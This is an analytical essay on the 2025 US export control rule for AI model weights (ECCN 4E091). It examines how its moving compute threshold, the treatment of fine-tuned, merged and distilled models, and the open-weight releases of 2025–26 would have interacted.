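Without the sentence about algorithmic improvements, N would have tended to fall between releases, because people need fewer operations to reproduce a given model as researchers publish better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months.

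Over two years, the two ends of that interval give results that differ by a factor of about eight. If matching a certain published model takes 8 × 10^26 operations today, it would take 10^26 after two years of halving every eight months, but about 3 × 10^25 at the fast end of the interval and about 2.4 × 10^26 at the slow end. The estimate also concerns how well models predict text, which is related to benchmark scores but not identical to them, and it covers a period before long chains of reasoning became common.

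A closed model could thus have been exempt one year and controlled the next, even if nobody had altered it or withdrawn an open model. BIS recognized this problem and wrote that N should not decrease with algorithmic improvements, "to provide certainty for this exclusion". This worked well enough as long as the same published model remained the best, because a figure did not change once established.

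BIS did not explain what should happen when a better model, trained with less compute, became the best published one. Suppose N starts at 3 × 10^26. Sixteen months later, published methods are four times as efficient, and somebody publishes a model that is clearly better than the previous best. Matching the new model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations with the latest methods, but would have taken 6 × 10^26 with the old ones. Recalculating N from scratch gives 1.5 × 10^26. If N is not allowed to fall, it stays at 3 × 10^26. If algorithmic improvements are not counted at all, N rises to 6 × 10^26.

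The middle figure seems to fit Note 2 best. A drop to 1.5 × 10^26 would be a decrease caused by algorithmic improvement, which the note was meant to prevent. A rise to 6 × 10^26 would be inconsistent with the requirement to use the most efficient published methods. Still, "should" is a weak word for a regulation, and a future administration that wanted tighter control could have argued that the promise protected a figure only until a new model replaced the one it was based on.

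If the threshold had stayed at 3 × 10^26 operations, any closed developer could have used the newly published methods with 2.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice as many as it would take to match the best published model. The resulting model would probably have been better than anything available to download, and it would have been exempt. A fixed threshold would have given developers certainty, but each improvement in training methods would have widened the gap between exempt closed models and the models available to everyone.

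On this reading, the threshold could rise but could fall only in limited cases. Note 2 concerned models that had "been published", so a developer would not have lowered N by later taking its weights off the internet. But the rule protected N only against decreases caused by algorithmic improvements. N could still have fallen if officials adopted new benchmarks that ranked a model trained with less compute first, or if a mistaken estimate was corrected.

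### Who would have decided

In the preamble, BIS assigned the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models, and the Department of Energy to determine the most powerful open-weight model. Note 2 did not require either of them to do anything. A developer could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the two bodies, "should such opinions have been published". Otherwise it could send BIS a classification request. Exporters of all sorts of goods send these requests when they are unsure which entry on the control list applies, and BIS replies with the correct one.

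Read literally, Note 2 would therefore have prevented a developer from estimating N itself. If the government had published no value, the developer would have had to ask BIS for one. Under the EAR, BIS is supposed to answer a classification request within 14 days, which is realistic for a machine part with a data sheet. For a model, BIS would first have had to choose the benchmarks, rank the published models and estimate the compute needed for a training run that had never happened. BIS also normally sends its answers only to the applicant, so a competitor with a similar model would have had to make its own request.

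If N could rise but not fall, old guidance would have been fairly safe to use. A developer that stayed below a figure published in January would still have been protected in December, and would have lost only the benefit of any releases that had raised N in the meantime. The government could have published an estimate once or twice a year without putting developers who relied on it in breach of the rule. This may be the strongest practical argument for reading Note 2 as a ratchet.

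Note 2 did not set a date for the comparison, but the natural one is the day of the export. A developer holding a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might have needed a licence on Monday, when N was below 10^26, but not on Tuesday, after somebody had published the weights of a much stronger model. A careful developer would still have waited for guidance or a ruling, so in practice the timing would have depended on how quickly the government acted.

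BIS did not settle these questions, although it had time to. It asked for comments on the rule, and the docket lists 67 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but it moved to rescind the rule and never issued a revised version. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Note 2 still referred developers to it by its old name.

### The effect on training abroad

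The moving threshold also affected the chip half of the rule, because BIS used 4E091 to limit what some chip buyers could do with their chips. Companies in the listed countries could import advanced chips under the licence exception if they signed a certificate. According to the text in AGORA, it required them to promise not to rent the chips to companies based elsewhere for training 4E091 models. BIS put a similar condition on the foreign data centres it approved. The copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs-information website, shows that these data centres could not train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries without permission.

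These limits would also have loosened whenever N rose above 10^26. Suppose a Japanese cloud company had imported its chips under the exception, and an Indian customer wanted to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company would have needed BIS's permission while N was below 10^26, but not once somebody published a model that raised N to 3 × 10^26, even though the customer's model might have turned out better than the published one.

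Certainty mattered even more for training than for exports. A large training run can take months and cost a great deal, and the parties have to know at the start whether the finished weights will fall under 4E091. If N could drop partway through, a cloud company might start a job lawfully and be in breach of its certificate by the time it finished.

### The case for not controlling what is already available

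BIS gave two reasons for the moving threshold. The first was to reduce the economic impact on developers of closed models. The second was that anyone could obtain the best open model, so people with hostile aims would have "no incentive" to steal or divert a weaker closed one, and controlling it would achieve little. BIS justified the base threshold similarly, arguing that it was too late to control the weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because they were already stored all over the world and available from foreign sources.

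The argument about incentives is sound for a closed model that is worse than the best open one at everything. But because Note 2 compared the number of operations used in training, it would also have exempted some closed models that were better than the best open one, and those would have been worth stealing. Even a model weaker on average might have been the best available at one dangerous task. A thief might also have wanted to study a weaker model's weights for clues about its developer's unpublished methods.

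These objections are weaker against the economic reason. If foreign customers can download a model for free, requiring a licence for an American model of similar quality mainly reduces its developer's sales. This is an old argument in export control, usually called foreign availability, and Part 768 of the EAR contains a procedure for it. An exporter can claim that buyers can get a comparable item from outside the United States in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. If BIS agrees, it can remove the control or grant licences more freely, although the president can keep the control for national security reasons.

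Part 768 would probably not have helped a developer of closed models. It covers items that BIS controls for national security reasons, as the control list uses that term, and BIS gave regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for controlling 4E091. Note 2 gave these developers relief on more generous terms. An American open model counted towards N just as a foreign one did, and the exemption required neither proof that foreign buyers were using the model nor a case-by-case finding by BIS. But Note 2 had no counterpart to the president's power to keep a control in place, so if an open release had raised N to a level that alarmed the government, BIS would have had to amend the entry.

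The United States had already spent decades raising a fixed limit in its export controls on computers. It required licences for computers above a set speed, and had to keep increasing that speed as ordinary machines caught up. In January 2001 the government raised the limit for a group of countries that included China and Russia from 28,000 to 85,000 million theoretical operations a second. A year later it raised the limit again, to 190,000. Regulators have since changed the unit to weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second adjusted for the type of processor, but the limits have kept rising. By January 2025 the EAR controlled technology for making computers above 24 weighted teraflops, but made such technology ineligible for one licence exception only above 70.

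Officials made each of these changes by hand, and the process was slow. The United States agrees many of its limits with about forty other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls, and then has to write them into its own regulations. A 2016 rule reproduced by vLex, a legal database, implemented a higher limit for computers agreed at the forum's 2015 meeting. A statute from the late 1990s also required the president to report the new figure to Congress, which he did on 1 June 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not implement some changes agreed in December 2021, including revisions to the computer entries, until 2023. A delay of a year or more is awkward for computers, but it could exceed the commercial life of an AI model.

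With Note 2, BIS tried to avoid this by letting the limit move without a new regulation, but exporters could not look the limit up. Although the computer limits were often out of date, they were printed in the EAR, so a manufacturer could check a machine against them in minutes.

For chips, BIS dealt with the same difficulty by setting a schedule in advance, because it expected the computing clusters used for the most advanced models to keep growing. An approved data centre company from outside the listed countries could have installed up to 633 million units of processing performance in any one country by the end of March 2025, and the limit would have risen each quarter to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these limits about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. It could have raised the threshold for weights on a similar schedule, which would have been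 easier to comply with, but BIS would have had to forecast what developers were going to publish.

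## How fine-tuned and other derived models were treated

Instead of training a large model from scratch, many companies alter an existing one, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Under the BIS rule, if someone altered a published model and published the new version, the new weights were also outside the EAR. If a company altered a published model and kept the result private, the new weights were exempt only if the added training stayed within a limit. An altered version of a controlled model remained controlled, however small the change.

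### Altering a published model and publishing the result

The exemption for published weights depended only on whether the public could get them, so a developer could add any amount of training before release. Altered weights counted as a private version until they were released. Google DeepMind's *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it* describes a recent open-weight model based on the architecture of Gemma 4, one of the company's earlier open models. Under the 2025 rule, nobody would have had to count the operations used to train such a model, because the company offers the weights to everyone under a licence that allows redistribution.

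### Altering a published model and keeping the result private

According to Perkins Coie, 4E091 covered a closed model built on an open one if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the "total", whichever was higher. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, presents this as a limit on an exemption. The entry's main condition therefore still applied, and the limit mattered only for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations overall. A company that doubled the training of a small open model, from 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 operations, would have needed no licence.

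Perkins Coie's summary doesn't make clear whether the total covers only the training of the published model or also the private addition. ArentFox Schiff instead describes the 25% as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whether or not the company had built on that model. Both firms were paraphrasing the entry, so their wording isn't enough to establish what it required.

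Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a company privately trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The added training is 30% of the original training but 23% of the combined total, 2.6 × 10^26. The table also shows ArentFox Schiff's version, assuming that the best published model is a different one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

| What the 25% is a share of | Most the company could add | Result of adding 6 × 10^25 |
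|---|---|---|
| The published model's own training | 5 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| The combined training | About 6.7 × 10^25 | Exempt |
| The best published model's training | 7.5 × 10^25 | Exempt |

Let P be the number of operations used to train the published model and A the number added privately. If "total" means the original training, the 25% test is A > P/4. If it means the combined training, the test is A > (P + A)/4, which simplifies to A > P/3. The two readings give different results only when the addition is between a quarter and a third of the original training, as it is for the company in the example.

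The choice also determines whether the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 operations can affect the result. A model had to reach 10^26 total operations before 4E091 could cover it, and a quarter of any combined total above that is more than 2.5 × 10^25. On the combined reading, the percentage would always be the higher of the two limits for a model above the base threshold, so the fixed figure could never change the result.

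On the original reading, a model would be exempt if a company made it by adding 2.4 × 10^25 operations of training to a published model that took 9 × 10^25. The total would be 1.14 × 10^26, and the addition would be more than a quarter of the original training, but it would still be below the limit of 2.5 × 10^25. Lawyers usually avoid reading a regulation in a way that leaves part of it with no effect, which favours the original reading.

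BIS might still have had a reason to include a figure that never changed a result. A company modifying someone else's model may not know how many operations were used to train it, because the downloaded file shows the number of weights but not the amount of training data. If the company added only 2 × 10^25 operations, it could be sure of the exemption under any of these readings without knowing the original count. The original reading still seems more likely, and it was also safer for a company to follow because its limit was never higher than that of the combined reading.

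In January 2025 it made no practical difference which reading of "total" applied. A company building on Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 to reach the base threshold, far above the limit on either reading. If a published model was trained with less than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a private version of it could reach 10^26 only by exceeding the limit. The allowance for derived models would have helped companies only after somebody published a model trained with more operations than that.

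The moving threshold also applied. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the company in the example was exempt on any reading of the rule, because its combined total was 2.6 × 10^26. If the company had started from the best published model, and matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the moving threshold did not exempt the company.

Two companies might also alter the same model in turn. Suppose one adds 4 × 10^25 operations to the published model in the example and sells the private weights to another, which adds 4 × 10^25 more. Each addition is below 5 × 10^25, but their sum, 8 × 10^25, exceeds the limit on both readings of "total". The sensible approach would have been to count all training since the last published version, because otherwise companies could have avoided the limit by dividing a long run among affiliates. If the first company had published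 its version, the second would have started from a published model of 2.4 × 10^26 operations and could have added up to 6 × 10^25 on the original reading.

A company could use this allowance only if it started from published weights, not just a published architecture. The architecture is the arrangement of a model's calculations, which can be described in a paper or a short piece of code. In the Federal Register preamble to the rule, BIS said that architectures are often public or can be reverse engineered, while weights are valuable because producing new ones may be much harder. A developer that borrowed an architecture and trained new weights would presumably have had to count its whole training run.

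Phrases like "based on Gemma 4" can describe either practice. The difference would not have mattered for DiffusionGemma even if Google DeepMind had kept the model private. The "A4B" in its name means that about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights are active for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, Google DeepMind would need to train it on about a thousand trillion tokens to use 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Private versions of most small open models would have been just as far from the limit.

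### Altering a controlled model

A company that altered a closed model already covered by 4E091 received no comparable allowance. For models made abroad with controlled American chips, BIS stated this in a note to section 734.9(l). According to the text in AGORA, a foreign-made 4E091 item "includes any foreign produced item that is further trained or modified" by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques applied after the main training.

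Quantization means storing each weight with less precision. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at 16 bits per weight, and a quarter of that at 4 bits. The smaller version runs on cheaper hardware but usually loses some accuracy. Quantization can change every number in the file without any training. Without the note, the maker of a quantized version could have argued that it was a new model that had used almost no training operations.

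BIS worded the note so loosely that, read alone, it could turn any fine-tuned foreign model into a 4E091 item, including one built on a small published model. It must mean a foreign model that already met the description in 4E091 before somebody altered it, because otherwise the limits for private versions of published models would be useless outside the United States.

Section 734.9(l) covered foreign-made weights only if controlled chips or computers had produced them. Quantization takes much less computing power than training, so a company could train a model on controlled chips in the Gulf, quantize it on ordinary servers, and argue that those servers had produced the new file. The note suggests otherwise, since it treats the altered version as part of the original item, which was produced on controlled chips.

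Fine-tuning could also bring a closed model under control. Suppose the base threshold applies and a company has trained a closed model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations. If it fine-tunes the model with another 3 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and 4E091 covers it. Another company could do the same fine-tuning on a published model trained with the same number of operations and keep the result private. It would not need a licence, because 3 × 10^24 is well below the limit for derived models, even though the two private models might be equally capable.

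### Fine-tuning in approved data centres

According to the text in AGORA, BIS's guidelines in Supplement No. 10 allowed a company with approved foreign data centres to fine-tune an existing model controlled under 4E091 if this took no more than 25% of "the training operations of the original AI model". The company needed further permission to train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries or for a customer headquartered outside them.

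For a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the allowance was 10^26. An approved data centre could therefore have run a fine-tuning job as large as the smallest full training run that 4E091 controlled. BIS did not set a fixed minimum for this allowance, so for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations it was 3 × 10^25. BIS also did not specify whether several jobs on the same model counted together.

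Here BIS explicitly tied the 25% to the original model. If it meant the same in the test for private versions of published models, an approved data centre would have had the same percentage limit whether the starting model was published or controlled. That gives some further support to reading that test the same way, although a lawyer could reply that BIS used different words in the two provisions because it meant different things.

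The way operations were counted may also have differed. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, single quotation marks show that a term has a definition specific to one entry. BIS put "operations" in single quotation marks when it referred to 4E091, but not in the data-centre guidelines. A data-centre company could therefore have questioned whether the counting rules in 4E091, such as those for data generated by another model, applied to its 25% allowance.

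Weights produced by permitted fine-tuning remained restricted. Outside the listed countries, approved companies could store 4E091 weights only in secure facilities owned or operated by companies headquartered in a listed country. An Indian company with its own approved data centre in India could not have stored the weights there unless a company from a listed country operated the site, so the permission to fine-tune would have been of little use to it.

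Cloud companies that imported chips under the licence exception, without data-centre approval, signed a certificate that contained no allowance for fine-tuning. The entry counted fine-tuning as part of training, so a Japanese cloud company could not safely have assumed that it could fine-tune a controlled model for an Indian customer without asking BIS. An approved data-centre company could have done the same fine-tuning up to the 25% limit.

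A customer could also have a model fine-tuned without receiving its weights, because BIS imposed no new restrictions on access through programming interfaces. Some developers accept a customer's examples through such an interface, fine-tune the model on their own servers and return only the model's answers. An Indian bank could have had a controlled American model adapted to its documents this way, as long as the developer trained the model in a place where it could lawfully do so.

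### Adapters and merged models

A developer can fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's calculations. The adapter may contain less than one percent as many weights as the model, but training it does not reduce computation by the same proportion, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. The developer saves computation mainly by not calculating updates for the frozen weights, which reduces the usual six operations per weight per token to about four.

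Even so, adapters would almost never have reached the limit. Training an adapter for a model with 400 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 1.6 × 10^21 operations. To reach the limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have to train it on about 16 trillion tokens, enough to train a large model from scratch.

If the original model was controlled, it is less clear whether the adapter alone needed a licence. The heading of 4E091, as quoted on JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' client notes, covers "parameters" for a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. An adapter consists of parameters that are useful only with that model, so BIS could have argued that the heading covered them. The company could have answered that an adapter containing one percent of the weights is not the model and took only 1.6 × 10^21 operations to train. The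 dispute would have mattered little for security, since a recipient needs the original weights to use the adapter, and sending those already required a licence or an exception.

Merging creates a harder counting problem because it needs no training. A developer combines the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original, for example by averaging each pair. The merged model sometimes has skills from both. For a model with 400 billion weights, the averaging takes around a trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

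Suppose two companies start from the published model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and each privately adds 4 × 10^25. Both models are exempt. If the companies then merge them, the result includes 8 × 10^25 operations of private training. That is 40% of the original training and about 29% of the combined 2.8 × 10^26, so the merged model exceeds the limit under both readings of "total".

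This assumes that the training of both parents counts towards the merged model. That seems right, since the merged model would not exist without their training. Any training the parents shared would count only once, because the entry's technical notes rule out double counting. If only the averaging counted, a company could split a long training run into two shorter ones and merge the results, though the merged model might be weaker than one trained in a single continuous run.

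### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The entry's technical notes covered this in a rule on generated data, but the rule applied only if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model.

If the rule also applied to the additions that companies made to published models, a slightly larger addition could have sharply increased the number of operations counted. Suppose a company starts from the published model of 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further on unpublished text generated by its own closed model, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. If the further training takes 2 × 10^25 operations, the generated text accounts for 9% of the new model's training, so only those operations count and the model is exempt. If it takes 3 × 10^25, the share is 13%, and the company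 must also count the closed model's training. The counted addition is then at least 1.8 × 10^26 operations, far above the limit.

The one-tenth threshold therefore mattered more than the 25% threshold for companies that distilled from a closed model. In this example, a company would have crossed the one-tenth threshold at about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that generated the data with a published model would have added only the operations used to generate that data.

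A company can gain a lot from distillation while staying well below a tenth. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described fine-tuning several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The distilled version solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for secondary-school students.

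If each example contained 10,000 tokens, which is probably generous, one pass through the data would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25. A company could have done the same privately with a much larger open model without approaching any threshold in the rule.

### Reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answers that succeed more likely. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model solved 47% of the contest problems, well below the distilled version's score. The operation count is evidently a poor measure of how much an alteration has improved a model, since one method can produce much larger gains than another from the same starting point.

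Reinforcement learning did much better with a stronger starting model. DeepSeek applied it to the base version of its open model V3 to make R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The model's score on the same contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 101,000 chip-hours, under 4% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. Chip-hours track operations only roughly, but the added share of operations was probably well below 25%.

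DeepSeek published R1-Zero, and V3 was far below the base threshold anyway. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights active for each, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The fixed allowance for private versions of open models was more than seven times that amount. For the published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit on the original reading was 5 × 10^25, more than the whole training of Llama 3.1 405B. A company could have used that much computation for reinforcement learning and kept the resulting model private without a licence.

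Companies would also have had to decide which operations in reinforcement learning counted. Generating an answer takes about two operations per active weight per token, and training on it takes about six. A company may generate many answers and discard most of them. Suppose it spends 4 × 10^25 operations further training the published model, which originally took 2 × 10^26, and another 2 × 10^25 generating the answers. If only the training counts, the added operations are below the limit on both readings of "total". If the generation counts too, the added operations come to 6 × 10^25, and whether they exceed the limit depends on the reading.

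BIS told developers to count all training after the initial run but not the collection and preparation of data. In reinforcement learning, a model usually generates the answers it learns from, and this step could fall under either description. The model can't learn this way without generating answers, which suggests that generation is part of training. However, BIS wrote a special rule to count operations spent on data from another model, which it would hardly have needed if generation always counted. That rule doesn't clearly apply when a model produces its own data.

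Counting generation would have made the limit somewhat stricter, but the limit still would not have followed changes in capability. NTIA had warned in 2024 that open weights make fine-tuning much easier for harmful purposes, including removing a model's safeguards, as well as for good ones. Such changes can take little compute. A company might instead use 6 × 10^25 operations to train the same published model on Hindi and Tamil text. The resulting model could be much more useful to Indian customers and no better at anything BIS feared, but it would have needed a licence on the original reading.

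## What the open releases of 2025 and 2026 would have done to the threshold

If BIS had enforced the rule, the open releases of 2025 and 2026 would probably have left the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers published far better models in those two years, but trained them with so little compute that matching the best one would have taken fewer than 10^26 operations. This conclusion relies on estimates, because developers often publish weights without fully explaining how they produced them.

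BIS never named the benchmarks for the comparison in Note 2, but the Epoch Capabilities Index is close to what the note describes. The index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

### The leading open-weight models

Most of the scores below come from a table that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2026. The scores for DeepSeek-V3, R1 and the first Kimi K2 come from a slightly earlier edition of the table. Where a model appears in both editions, its two scores differ by less than a point. The R1 score is for the version DeepSeek published in May 2025, not the January original.

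| Released | Model | Developer | Country | Index score | Training operations | Would it have raised the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10^24, estimated from disclosed figures | No |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | DeepSeek | China | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24, estimated | No |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | China | 140.6 | 3.0 × 10^24, estimated | No |
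| Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Alibaba | China | 145.0 | 4.8 × 10^24, estimated | No |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | United States | 140.6 | 4.9 × 10^24, estimated | No |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | China | 146.1 | 4.2 × 10^24, estimated | No |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | 146.6 | 4.2 × 10^24, estimated | No |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | China | 148.4 | 5.8 × 10^24, estimated | No |
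| Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | 151.4 | Unknown | Probably not |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | 149.7 | 9.7 × 10^24, estimated | No |
| Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | 152.7 | Unknown | Probably not |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| Aug 2026 (announced) | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |

Open developers were training much better models with much less compute. The best open score rose by almost 20 points in 18 months, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The largest estimated training compute, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is less than a tenth of the base threshold and about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

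Twelve of the thirteen models are Chinese. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, was never the best published model by this measure, because less than two weeks earlier Alibaba had released a version of Qwen3 that scored over four points higher. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested one of the later models, GLM-5.2, and similarly concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, according to CAISI's summary. Note 2 required this kind of ranking.

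Legally, a Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by publishing a good enough model, because Note 2 applied regardless of a model's country of origin. Based on the evidence here, the Chinese models were good enough to serve as the comparison but used too little training compute to move the threshold.

### Working out the operations

For DeepSeek-V3, the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token gives

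6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

which agrees with Epoch's figure. DeepSeek's chip-hours offer a check. If the chips had run at 10^15 operations a second for all 2.8 million hours, they would have performed about 10^25 operations. The estimate therefore implies that they worked at a third of that speed, which is plausible for a large training run.

The formula omits the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, which grow in number with the length of the text. It also omits reinforcement learning and other later training, and the computation used to generate data with other models. R1's later training seems to have been modest, since Epoch's estimate for the May version is only about a fifth higher than its estimate for V3, the model DeepSeek built it on.

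The two methods agree less well for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 5.1 billion active weights and 2.1 million chip-hours but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". To reach Epoch's total of 4.9 × 10^24 by the formula, OpenAI would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Either Epoch's total is too high, or OpenAI used a great deal of computation that the formula misses, perhaps for reinforcement learning, where its techniques were similar to those behind its closed model o3.

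This disagreement doesn't matter for the threshold. At 10^15 operations a second, 2.1 million chip-hours allow at most 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H100 chips can work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, but even at that speed the maximum would be 1.5 × 10^25. Disclosing this chip-hour figure is therefore enough to show that the model is below the base threshold, even if estimates of its exact total differ several-fold.

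### Whether any release would have raised the threshold

A release would have moved the threshold only if N, the number of operations needed to match it, was above 10^26. If a developer publishes its methods along with its weights, N can't be much higher than the number of operations the developer used, because an outsider could repeat the training run. For the models whose training compute has been estimated, N would therefore have been around 10^25 or less.

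The harder cases are Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, which score higher than any model whose operations Epoch AI has estimated. Their scores give a rough idea of N. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It also finds that, over a longer period, developers of leading language models have multiplied their training computation by about five each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, which adds a further factor of nearly three a year. If these two factors, which multiply to about 14, produced the yearly 14-point rise, each extra point requires about 20% more operations when methods stay the same.

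Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.2 scored 4.3 points more, so matching it would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. An open model would have had to score about 163 to raise N to 10^26. GPT-5.5 Pro, one of OpenAI's best closed models of spring 2026, scored 161.3.

This conversion is crude because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning rather than larger runs, and the figure for algorithmic progress comes from an earlier period. But the conclusion holds even if the conversion is far off. If methods had improved tenfold each year instead of threefold, N for GLM-5.2 would still be only about 2 × 10^25.

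Kimi K3 is the least certain case. Moonshot says it has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), making it one of the largest open models ever released. Qwen3-235B uses a little under a tenth of its weights for each token. If K3 used a full tenth, 280 billion, Moonshot would have needed about 60 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. That isn't impossible, but if K3 used a smaller share, it would have needed even more tokens. K3's abilities don't suggest an unusually large training run either. Its preliminary, unofficial Epoch score falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *On Kimi K3*.

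K3 might also have raised N in another way. In independent tests, it was far behind the best closed models in cyberattacks and mathematics, despite its high scores on popular benchmarks. The Decoder, an AI news site, suggests that these gaps could mean Moonshot relied on distillation. Suppose the way to match K3 with the fewest operations under BIS's rules was to train on unpublished answers from one closed model, and that more than a tenth of the training operations used those answers. BIS's counting rule for generated data would then have added the closed model's entire training total, perhaps hundreds of times 10^24 operations. N could have risen above the base threshold even though nobody had done a large training run on an open model. However, the distillation is only a conjecture, and an outsider might have found an ordinary way to match K3 with a lower count under BIS's rules.

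GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can improve a model without a new initial training run. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Unless the post-training was enormous, N would hardly have moved. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reported that Z.ai at first held back the weights to complete safety work. The model could not have counted towards N until Z.ai published them.

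The answer changes on the weaker reading of Note 2, under which officials would have ignored algorithmic improvements when estimating N. R1 scored nine points more than V3, mainly because of reinforcement learning techniques that DeepSeek published a week after BIS issued the rule. Models without such techniques had been gaining six points a year, so nine points is about a year and a half of progress for them. If each year of progress takes 14 times the operations, matching R1 with the older methods would have taken about 50 times the operations used for V3, or 1.7 × 10^26. On that reading, a Chinese model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would have raised the threshold above 10^26 in the month companies were due to comply.

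The figure of 1.7 × 10^26 deserves little weight in itself, but it suggests that the choice between the readings matters far more than it seemed to in the text of the rule. The moving threshold would have had no effect in two years of rapid open progress under the reading that uses current methods, but it could have begun exempting some of the largest closed models almost at once if methods were frozen in January 2025.

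### How many closed models exceeded 10^26

Perkins Coie had concluded that the base threshold covered no existing model. This stopped being true within weeks, when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. In a mid-2025 review of large models, Epoch AI identified 33 trained with at least 10^25 operations, but gave estimates above 10^26 for only two. It put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, based on xAI's statements and what was known about its hardware. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but called this estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

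Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^26 operations. A year later it was still the largest training run Epoch knew of. That makes two closed models documented above the base threshold, or three if Claude Opus 4 is counted.

The true count is probably higher. Epoch gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading closed models of 2026, because their developers have not disclosed enough. Its estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25. When Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate the totals of models whose true totals it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its GPT-5 estimate is too low by that much, GPT-5 is over the line.

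Some new flagships may not have passed 10^26. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes reports that companies were no longer gaining enough from larger initial training runs. Many people found GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing and saw it as evidence of this. If companies improved their models mainly through later training, some very capable ones could have stayed below the base threshold.

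Forecasts made before this became clear expected rapid growth. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) extrapolated spending on training and how companies divide it among runs of different sizes. They counted two publicly available models above 10^26 in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI separately projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts include any open models above 10^26, which 4E091 would not have covered. Kumar and Manning also warn that the rule might have discouraged companies from releasing models above 10^26.

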